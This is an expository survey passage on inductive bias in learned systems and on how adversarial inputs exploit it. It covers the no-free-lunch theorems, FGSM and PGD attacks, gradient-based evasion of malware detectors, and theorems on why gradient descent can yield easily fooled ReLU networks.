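# Inductive biases in learned systems and how adversarial inputs exploit them

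## What an inductive bias is and what makes an input adversarial

In machine learning, a designer supplies example inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The aim is generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs outside the training set, such as a photograph taken tomorrow. The examples alone don't determine those answers, because many rules fit every example but disagree on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever, other than the training data, makes it favor one of those rules over the others.

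A bias that suits ordinary inputs makes a system accurate, but an attacker can also exploit it. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen in order to make a system err, although the right answer is clear to the people who set the task. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint to notice that an image classifier (a system that sorts pictures into categories) mislabels with high confidence.

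### Choosing among rules that fit

In a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the training examples. This is the standard definition, and researchers still use its wording, for instance in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025).

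Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate inductive bias with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. The rules "blue blocks are stable and red ones are not" and "cubes are stable and spheres are not" fit these examples equally well, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. A designer who lets the learner use only shape gives it a bias that happens to be right. A learner restricted to size and color would also fit both examples, but it would wrongly predict that the blue sphere stays put.

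Inductive bias is easy to confuse with other kinds of bias. In statistics, a bias is a systematic error, such as a scale that reads two grams too high on average. In public debate, it usually means unequal treatment of groups of people, such as by race or gender. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) borrow a common definition from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which a bias is a departure from some standard of symmetry. An inductive bias departs from symmetry by favoring some rules over others that fit the data equally well. It need not involve error or unfairness, though a badly chosen one can lead to both.

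### Why a learner needs a bias

An example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows what happens without an inductive bias. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly colored and whether it smells. These features make eight possible kinds of bowl. If someone has tasted five of the eight kinds, each of the other three could still be tasty or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit everything known.

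Predicting "tasty" for all three untasted bowls gets all three right under one of the eight rules, two right under three rules, one right under three rules and none right under one rule. The average is 1.5 out of 3, or half. Any other set of predictions for these bowls gives the same counts, including one that reverses the pattern the first five bowls seemed to show.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the rules that fit what a learner has seen. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules remain, and at any unseen input each label is correct under exactly 1/k of them. In their example, a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they split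 evenly over all 19 possible answers for 0. One of them is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken as a remainder after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, and anyone who dismisses the cubic function as absurd is applying an inductive bias.

The best-known general result is the no-free-lunch theorem. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, the first does better than the second on unseen inputs for "as many" target rules as the second does better than the first. When a task has two labels, each answer is simply right or wrong, and every possible relation between inputs and labels is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 outside its training set. The theorem also applies to cross-validation, the routine practice of picking whichever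 method best predicts examples held back from training. Averaged over all possible relations, this does no better than picking the method that predicts them worst.

The theorem is limited by its assumption that all possible labelings are equally likely. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, this amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, since the next label stays a coin toss however many examples came before. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use data compression to argue that real tasks are different. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length can be shortened by even a dozen bits, so uniformly drawn data are almost always incompressible. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections far more than random labels would allow. They also reshaped tables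 of data on clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks' bias proved useful even though the data had no spatial layout.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the uniform distribution over tasks as a tool for proofs and says it is not meant to describe reality. He argues, however, that an uneven distribution does not by itself favor any particular algorithm. An algorithm's expected performance is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other describing how often each task occurs. The algorithm does well to the extent that the two lists align.

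Sterkenburg and Grünwald note a weaker result that requires no assumption about how common each task is. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some task that it fails to learn but another algorithm would learn. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the right bias cannot come entirely from past experience, because learning a bias from earlier tasks is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. They propose favoring rules that a short program can compute from information already at hand. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) tempers hopes for a universal method by treating the biases of deep networks as restrictive assumptions like any others.

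### Four places where a bias enters

Most of the systems in this field are neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple numerical units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. A bias can enter such a network in four places.

- The architecture, or layout of the network. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of an image, so a pattern it can detect in one corner it can detect in any other. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions of this kind from soft biases, which leave every solution available and merely favor some.
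- The objective, the quantity that training minimizes. A designer can add a penalty on large weights, known as a regularization term, so that of two networks with the same fit the one with smaller weights scores better.
- The optimizer, the procedure that searches for the weights. When infinitely many straight boundaries separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual loss heads for the one with the widest gap to the nearest training examples, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains. This part of the inductive bias has its own name, implicit bias.
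- The data and earlier training. The original labeled examples are not a bias in Mitchell's sense, but a designer's additions to them are. Adding shifted copies of each photograph under the same label steers the network toward rules that ignore position. Weights carried over from an earlier task can steer it too.

Researchers have paid particular attention to the optimizer in large networks. These networks can often fit their training data perfectly in many ways, some of which generalize well and others poorly, so a limit on model size cannot explain why they generalize. Recent accounts, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) analyzes, explain it by a learning algorithm that is implicitly biased toward simple models.

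### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spammers were altering their messages to get past filters well before deep learning. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the subject, the first systematic attacks targeted linear spam filters, which add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) showed how to attack both kinds with one method. The method uses the gradient, the list of rates at which a model's output changes as each input number changes. The attack starts from a malicious file and moves in small steps in the direction that lowers the detector's suspicion score fastest. If a step goes beyond a fixed distance from the original, the attack moves the file back to the edge of the permitted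 region.

Biggio and colleagues tested their evasion attack on detectors that count keywords in PDF files. The attack only added keywords, because removing them is hard to do without breaking the file. Adding five to ten was enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time, with the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker didn't know the detector's weights and instead used a substitute model fitted to 100 files that the real detector had labeled. Neural networks seemed much safer at first because their scores were flat over large regions, which gave the search no direction to follow. Many more attacks succeeded when the researchers also steered the search toward known legitimate files.

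Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the phenomenon in image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The search succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. Some of the altered images also misled networks trained separately. Between two handwritten-digit networks that differed only in width, the transfer rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Those rates are modest, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

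### Measuring the change and the damage

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how large a change is. Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ to the n numbers that make up an input. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

The first, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary straight-line distance. The second, the ℓ∞ norm, is the size of the largest single change. In a 28-by-28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

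The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input, measured in the chosen norm. It is a proxy for the requirement that people would still give the same answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of images. A file that stores eight bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore them too. How much larger ε can be depends on the data. In images of handwritten digits, most pixels are close to black or white, and people can still read the digits after every pixel has changed by a quarter of the brightness range.

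Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a system answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under every perturbation within the budget ε. The robustness margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the system's answer changes. An input counts toward robust accuracy if the system answers it correctly and its margin is larger than ε. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy when ε is zero and can only fall as ε grows.

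Checking every allowed perturbation is usually infeasible for a large network, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may cause more errors. Similarly, the smallest change found so far that causes an error gives only an upper limit on the margin.

### Two standard gradient attacks

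Training and gradient attacks both use gradients of the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output of a network with weights θ on input x gets further from the correct label y. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while a gradient attack holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

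Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which the network's ordinary training code can compute. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, moving the pixel up by ε if the sign is positive and down by ε if it is negative. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε could raise it more.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this perturbation shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with n even though the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after the attack. On GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the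 label of a sample image.

A deep network is only roughly linear near any given input, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

At each step t, the attack computes the gradient at the current point, takes a small step of size α, and applies the projection Π, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. FGSM is the special case of a single step from the original image with α = ε.

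Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much worse perturbations, but acknowledged that their evidence did not rule out rare, isolated ones. They also trained a network to resist such attacks by including perturbed images in its training, a method called adversarial training. The network kept 46% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

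### Average success and chosen failure

The no-free-lunch theorem does not explain these attacks. It concerns whole tasks that a learner handles badly, whereas adversarial inputs turn up in tasks that the system has, by the usual measure, learned well. Goldblum and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly. The connection between inductive bias and adversarial inputs lies in how designers judge success. Ordinary training aims at a low average loss over inputs as they naturally occur, while Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

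ordinary risk = average of L(θ, x, y)

adversarial risk = average of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget

A bias can make a classifier's error small on inputs drawn at random and leave it large on inputs chosen to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random and chosen perturbations on digit images. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the images hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations of about 0.06, chosen for the particular network, reduced accuracy to zero.

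The designers of the classifier for 3s and 7s assumed that evidence adds up pixel by pixel. With this bias, the classifier is easy to train and misclassifies 1.6% of real handwritten digits. An attacker exploits the bias by slightly changing all 784 pixels so that their small contributions point the same way. Handwriting almost never produces that pattern, so testing on ordinary digits doesn't reveal the errors it causes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks have much of the same weakness because engineers choose nearly linear units for ease of training.

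## Why gradient descent can settle on a network that is easy to fool

Some classifiers that fit the same training examples are much harder to fool than others, and the training algorithm's implicit bias helps determine which one training produces. The implicit bias of gradient descent favors robustness in linear classifiers, but in networks with one hidden layer it can lead to a classifier that a small perturbation fools, even when a far more robust network fits the data just as well.

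### Linear classifiers and the choice of norm

A linear classifier answers according to the sign of a weighted sum, the score w · x, so an attacker who adds δ to the input changes the score by w · δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack is the fast gradient sign method, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack moves the input straight along w or against it, and the score shifts by ε‖w‖₂. The robustness margin of a correctly classified input is therefore its score divided by a norm of the weights:

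ℓ2 margin = |w · x| / ‖w‖₂

ℓ∞ margin = |w · x| / ‖w‖₁

Mathematicians call the norm in the denominator the dual of the norm that measures the attack. Two classifiers can have the same margin under one attack norm and different margins under another. Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single input number and ignores 99 others, while a second puts a weight of 0.1 on all 100. Both have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so if both give an input a score of 1, its ℓ2 margin is 1 in each case. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 for the first classifier and 10 for the second. An attacker who may change every number can flip the second classifier's decision by changing each one by just over 0.1, but must change the one number the first classifier uses by more than 1 to flip its decision.

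Gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) with labels y of +1 or −1, keeps ‖w‖₂ small relative to the scores, although the loss contains no penalty on the weights. Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, larger weights always lower the loss further, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. Late in training, the examples with the lowest scores dominate. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss as one with a score of 20. The direction settles on the boundary with the widest gap to the training examples, which Vardi describes as the solution of a maximum-margin problem:

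minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

When the lowest score is fixed at 1, the nearest example is 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest ℓ2 margin. In the long run, ordinary training therefore finds the linear classifier that is most robust to ℓ2 perturbations of the training examples.

Other training methods minimize other norms. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favors a small ‖w‖₁ and so protects against ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient descent also favors a small ‖w‖₁ if the architecture replaces each weight with a product of two trainable weights. This tends to leave most weights near zero. In linear convolutional networks, gradient descent favors weights that contain few frequencies. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, credit Faghri and colleagues (2021) with showing that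 such biases help robustness in linear regression. However, the weights that best protect against perturbations measured in one norm can protect poorly against those measured in another.

### A margin in the wrong space

The networks in most of the theorems have two layers and compute

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Each neuron j has a list of input weights wⱼ, an offset bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. Engineers usually call the offset a "bias", which is unrelated to inductive bias. The neuron applies the function max(0, z), called ReLU, so it is active when z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The sign of N(x) is the network's answer.

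These networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α, here α². This scaling never changes the network's answers, so its robustness depends only on the direction of θ, the vector of all parameters.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li in 2019, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky in 2020, extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous ReLU networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate their theorem for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that training with the logistic or exponential loss reaches a point where the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. The direction of θ then converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

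minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, like a flat point on a curve, but it may not even be a local optimum. The theorem holds for networks of any width and for any starting weights from which training reaches a low loss.

The problem resembles the one for linear classifiers, but it measures the size of the parameters instead of the steepness of the function. In a linear classifier these are the same, because w is also the rate at which the score changes with the input. In a ReLU network, the steepness near an input depends on which neurons are active there, and many small weights can together make the function steep.

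An example by Vardi and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. The training set has d examples, half of them positive, each of length √d and pointing along its own axis. Two networks each have one neuron per example, with vⱼ = yⱼ. For d = 10,000, they compare as follows.

| | Network with offsets | Network without offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights wⱼ | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Offset bⱼ | −1 | 0 |
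| Score yᵢN(xᵢ) on every training example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| ℓ2 change needed to flip an answer | at least 50 | about 2.8 |

In the first network, the offsets keep each neuron well below its activation threshold on every example but its own. A training input has to move by √d/2 = 50 before a second neuron can affect the output. The second network has a larger margin in parameter space because the sum of its squared parameters is half as large. But each of its neurons sits exactly at the threshold on every example but its own. An attacker can fool this network by adding 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples to a positive one. The output of each of the 5,000 negative neurons then rises by 0.0004, and together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2 for any d.

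### One perturbation for every training example

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens much more generally. They consider m training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal, meaning their inner products xᵢ · xⱼ are small compared with d. Any two such inputs are at most 2√d apart, so no classifier can have robustness margins of larger order than √d on both classes.

A network with margins of that order exists. If no inner product exceeds cd in size, for some constant c below 1, one neuron per example is enough. The construction sets

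wⱼ = 2xⱼ / (d(1 − c)), bⱼ = −(1 + c)/(1 − c), vⱼ = yⱼ

The input to each neuron is then 1 on its own example and at most −1 on the others. A perturbation of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes a neuron's input by at most ½, so the example's own neuron stays active, the others stay inactive, and the network's answer doesn't change.

Gradient flow goes elsewhere. For every two-layer network that is a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, there is a single vector

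z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0

that flips all the training examples. Subtracting z from any positive example changes its score from 1 to −1 or less, and adding z to any negative example does the reverse. If both classes make up a fixed share of the data, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). With m in proportion to d, a perturbation of constant length is enough, although the robust network withstands one of order √d.

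The proof uses the stationarity conditions, which force each neuron's input weights to be a weighted sum of training inputs. Positive examples have a plus sign in this sum and negative examples a minus sign if the neuron's output weight is positive, and the signs are reversed if it is negative. The vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ therefore points broadly along the weights of every positive neuron and against those of every negative neuron, and near-orthogonality prevents the cross terms from canceling this alignment. When an attacker subtracts z from a positive example, no positive neuron's output rises. The first part of the step brings the negative neurons to their thresholds, and the rest increases their combined output until the score has fallen by 2.

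This argument also helps explain why one perturbation can often fool a real network on many inputs, and why adversarial inputs made for one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues found with their digit classifiers. In the theorem, z depends only on the training data. All the two-layer networks that gradient flow can reach on those data have the same weakness, whatever their width and starting weights, because their weights are built from the same examples with the same signs.

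The theorem applies only to small datasets. It requires the number of training examples, m, to satisfy m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where d is the input dimension and p is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples. For d = 10,000, this allows up to 3,333 examples if they are all orthogonal. Random inputs of that dimension typically have inner products of around 100 in size, and a largest value of 300 lowers the limit to 11 examples. Vardi and colleagues can relax the limit to count only examples on the margin, with scores of 1, but it is hard to know in advance how many there will be.

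Their experiments suggest that the effect extends well past the limit. They trained networks on random points with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. They kept training after every label was right, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples were then within 10% of the lowest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But because the labels were random, the networks were memorizing, so the experiments could not show whether a network that predicts new inputs well is just as fragile.

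### Good predictions and small margins together

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, answered that question for clustered data. In their setting, each input is one of k cluster centers plus random noise, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same label. The centers have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The training set must contain at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

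With high probability, every network that is a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem then labels nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has many more parameters than training examples, so implicit bias prevents harmful overfitting in this setting. But a single perturbation flips the answer on nearly all new inputs. The perturbation is now a multiple of the sum of the cluster centers, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/k) when both labels have a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster also labels new inputs correctly, and for large enough d, perturbations of length up to √d/8 do not change its answers.

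The perturbation depends only on the cluster centers and their labels. An attacker could in principle estimate it from a separate sample of data and use it against a network without seeing that network or its training set.

Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with nearest-neighbor classification, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If the noise is small, both methods classify new inputs correctly. An attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to change the nearest-neighbor prediction, but a much smaller one is enough to change the network's. The clusters are far apart and ordinary accuracy is the same, so the difference in robustness comes from the two methods' inductive biases. Making the network wider doesn't help. Other theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a network needs many parameters to fit its data smoothly, but Frei and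 colleagues show that having many parameters is not enough.

The conditions are demanding, at least with the constants used in the proof. If the centers are exactly orthogonal and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, d must exceed about 1.4 million before the conditions allow even two clusters. For comparison, a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. If the noise is smaller by a factor of √d, the conditions allow 26 clusters at d = 10,000.

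### How averaging makes a network fragile

The stationarity conditions show that the trained network is fragile, but they don't determine which network it is. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that if the starting weights are small, each neuron ends up pointing toward the average of all the cluster centers in one class. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this conjecture for two-layer networks with fixed output weights. The proof covers ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, whereas the earlier theorems describe a limit that training only approaches.

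Averaging begins early in training, while the weights are still tiny. At this stage they barely grow, but they do turn. A neuron with a positive output weight turns toward the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. The ReLU gives every example that activates the neuron equal influence, so the neuron moves toward the class average instead of the nearest cluster. The weights then grow while keeping roughly the same direction. Up to a scaling factor, the result is

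f(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ · x/d) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ · x/d)

where μⱼ is the center of cluster j, and the two sums run over the positive and the negative clusters. However many neurons the network has, it acts as if it had only two. This is one form of the wider tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules.

Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100 orthogonal clusters, 50 for each label, with centers of length √d = 100. At a positive center, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. An attacker subtracts a hundredth of every positive center and adds a hundredth of every negative center. The first term falls by 50 × 0.01, from 1 to 0.5, and the second rises from 0 to 0.5. The score is now zero, and any further step in the same direction flips the answer. The 100 small changes are orthogonal and each has length 1, so the whole perturbation has length √100 = 10, or √(d/k) in general.

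A network with a separate thresholded neuron for each cluster doesn't add up these small changes, because 99 of its neurons stay inactive. The attacker has to make the input less similar to its own cluster's center or move it most of the way to another center, which takes a change of order √d, or 100. The centers are √2 × 100 ≈ 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand changes of more than about 71 at both of two centers with opposite labels.

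These numbers only illustrate the scaling. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, so for 100 clusters d would have to be at least 10²⁰ times some constant. They say they chose such conditions to keep the calculations manageable, and that weaker ones may be enough. In a simulation with d = 3,072 and k = 10, well outside the range of the proof, the neurons still learned averages.

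### Keeping the clusters apart

If averaging causes the weakness, a designer can try to change what the neurons turn toward. Min and Vidal do this by replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version. The contribution of a neuron becomes

vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 3, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input produces a quarter of its usual output.

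The extra factor also affects training. If a neuron's weights have a cosine of 0.8 with one cluster center and 0.4 with another in the same class, the two clusters pull on it equally under the ReLU. With p = 3, the nearer cluster pulls four times as hard (0.8²/0.4² = 4), and the imbalance grows as the neuron turns toward it. Different neurons can therefore settle on different clusters.

Min and Vidal scale their data so that the cluster centers have length 1. For K clusters with little noise, the averaging classifier fails at a radius of about 1/√K, while the classifier with one neuron per cluster withstands attacks up to about √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that training would find the second classifier, and proved it for p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). They also showed that no classifier can withstand attacks larger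 than √2/2 on such data without losing accuracy. Changing the activation function is therefore enough to make the implicit bias of gradient flow favor the robust classifier, without adversarial examples in training.

The proof makes assumptions that ordinary training doesn't satisfy. It uses squared error instead of the usual classification losses, and it requires starting weights in which some neuron is already clearly closest to each cluster center. Random starting weights in high dimensions are almost equally far from all the centers. But Min and Vidal found in experiments that training from random starting weights still led to the robust classifier. The overall size of the starting weights mattered more, and it has to be small because large weights leave random components in directions where the data hardly vary, which an attacker can exploit.

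Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but trained the network to identify each input's cluster instead of its class. To get a two-class answer, they added up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster center, and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

Finer labels do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly but can be fooled by a perturbation of order √(d/k), because each neuron combines the centers of all the clusters in its class. Gradient descent avoids this solution. Its implicit bias therefore contributes to robustness when the labels separate the clusters, but undermines it when they don't.

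### A robust solution that training reaches too slowly

Even when implicit bias points to the most robust classifier, training may stop long before reaching it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyze what may be the smallest interesting case. There are two training points on a line, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1. The network has two neurons with fixed output weights:

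N(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The most robust boundary is at 0, which gives both points a margin of 1. Gradient flow and gradient descent with ordinary steps both converge to it. But for almost all starting weights that classify both points correctly, the gap between the actual margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. To halve the gap, ln t has to double, which means squaring the number of steps. Halving the gap that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total, and halving it again takes about a trillion.

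The reason lies in the formula for the boundary. After an early phase, each neuron is active on only one of the two points, and the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The boundary can then approach 0 only if the denominator grows. With the exponential loss used here, each step adds an amount proportional to e^(−score) to the weights. As the scores rise, the steps shrink, and the weights grow only in proportion to ln t.

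Engineers commonly start with random weights and offsets of zero. In this small network, that puts the boundary exactly at 0 whenever the network classifies both points correctly. Training then makes the margin worse at first, because a difference in size between the two starting weights pulls the offsets apart, and improves it only later. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, and the network learned to classify both points in 2,368 of them. In about a tenth of those, the numerator settled at 1 or more. Bringing such a network within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of about 100, and so roughly e¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 40 digits.

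Researchers already knew that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction this slowly in linear classifiers. The slow convergence does little harm to clean accuracy there because, as Vardi reports, a linear classifier has a large enough margin on enough training examples to predict well long before its direction has converged. It is a bigger problem for a robustness guarantee that depends on the final direction. Some variants of gradient descent enlarge the steps as the loss falls and converge much faster in linear models, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network such steps can overshoot or permanently switch neurons off. They expect convergence to be just as slow in larger networks, since the two-neuron system can arise inside them, but they proved the rate only for the two-neuron system.

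### Deeper networks and real images

The maximum-margin theorem also covers deep homogeneous networks, but the proofs that the solution is fragile apply only to two-layer networks. Min and Vidal tested several models on simulated data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with the smooth activation function tanh, and a linear classifier all fell far short of the best possible robustness, while the polynomial network with p = 3 came close.

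Many practical networks are not homogeneous. Residual networks, for example, have skip connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of such networks was not well understood, and the evidence for them is experimental. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes. They trained a second copy on all ten classes and combined its outputs into a two-group answer. The second copy was more accurate under PGD attacks with ℓ2 budgets. The same was true for telling odd from even handwritten digits.

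Those results fit the averaging theory, but finer labels also give a network more information about each image, which could help for other reasons. Li and colleagues tested the theory more directly by examining neurons' weights. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network and trained only the last layers. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, each neuron's weights aligned about equally with all five classes under one label. With ten labels, each neuron's weights aligned mostly with one class. But the earlier layers had already learned to separate the ten classes, so the data reaching the new layers resembled the theorem's clusters from the start.

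All of these theorems concern ℓ2 perturbations and data for which a robust classifier can be written down explicitly. Researchers generally believe that much more robust networks exist for photographs, but they cannot construct one from a known set of cluster centers. Min and Vidal also tested their polynomial activation on real images. In two-layer networks that distinguish odd from even digits, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the ReLU. Robustness also improved on photographs of objects, which a pretrained network had first converted into lists of features. The theory for clusters would suggest that neurons in the digit networks learn individual digits, but they did not. Instead, the hidden layer's outputs varied in more independent directions, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this accounts for the gain.

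## The preference for simple features and for texture over shape

Trained networks tend to learn simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. Feature averaging, in which neurons learn the average of a class instead of its separate clusters, is one case of this bias. Most training sets offer several ways to predict the label. For example, a network can tell swans from bears by color or by shape, and color is easier to learn, although it fails on polar bears. Simplicity bias helps explain why large networks predict new inputs well, but it can also make a network depend on one easily altered pattern when the data contain others that are harder for an attacker to change.

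### Networks that use one feature out of fifty

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this preference on artificial data, where they knew exactly how simple each feature was. They define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label. The first number is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates them. For each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternate over five separate intervals, or slabs, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

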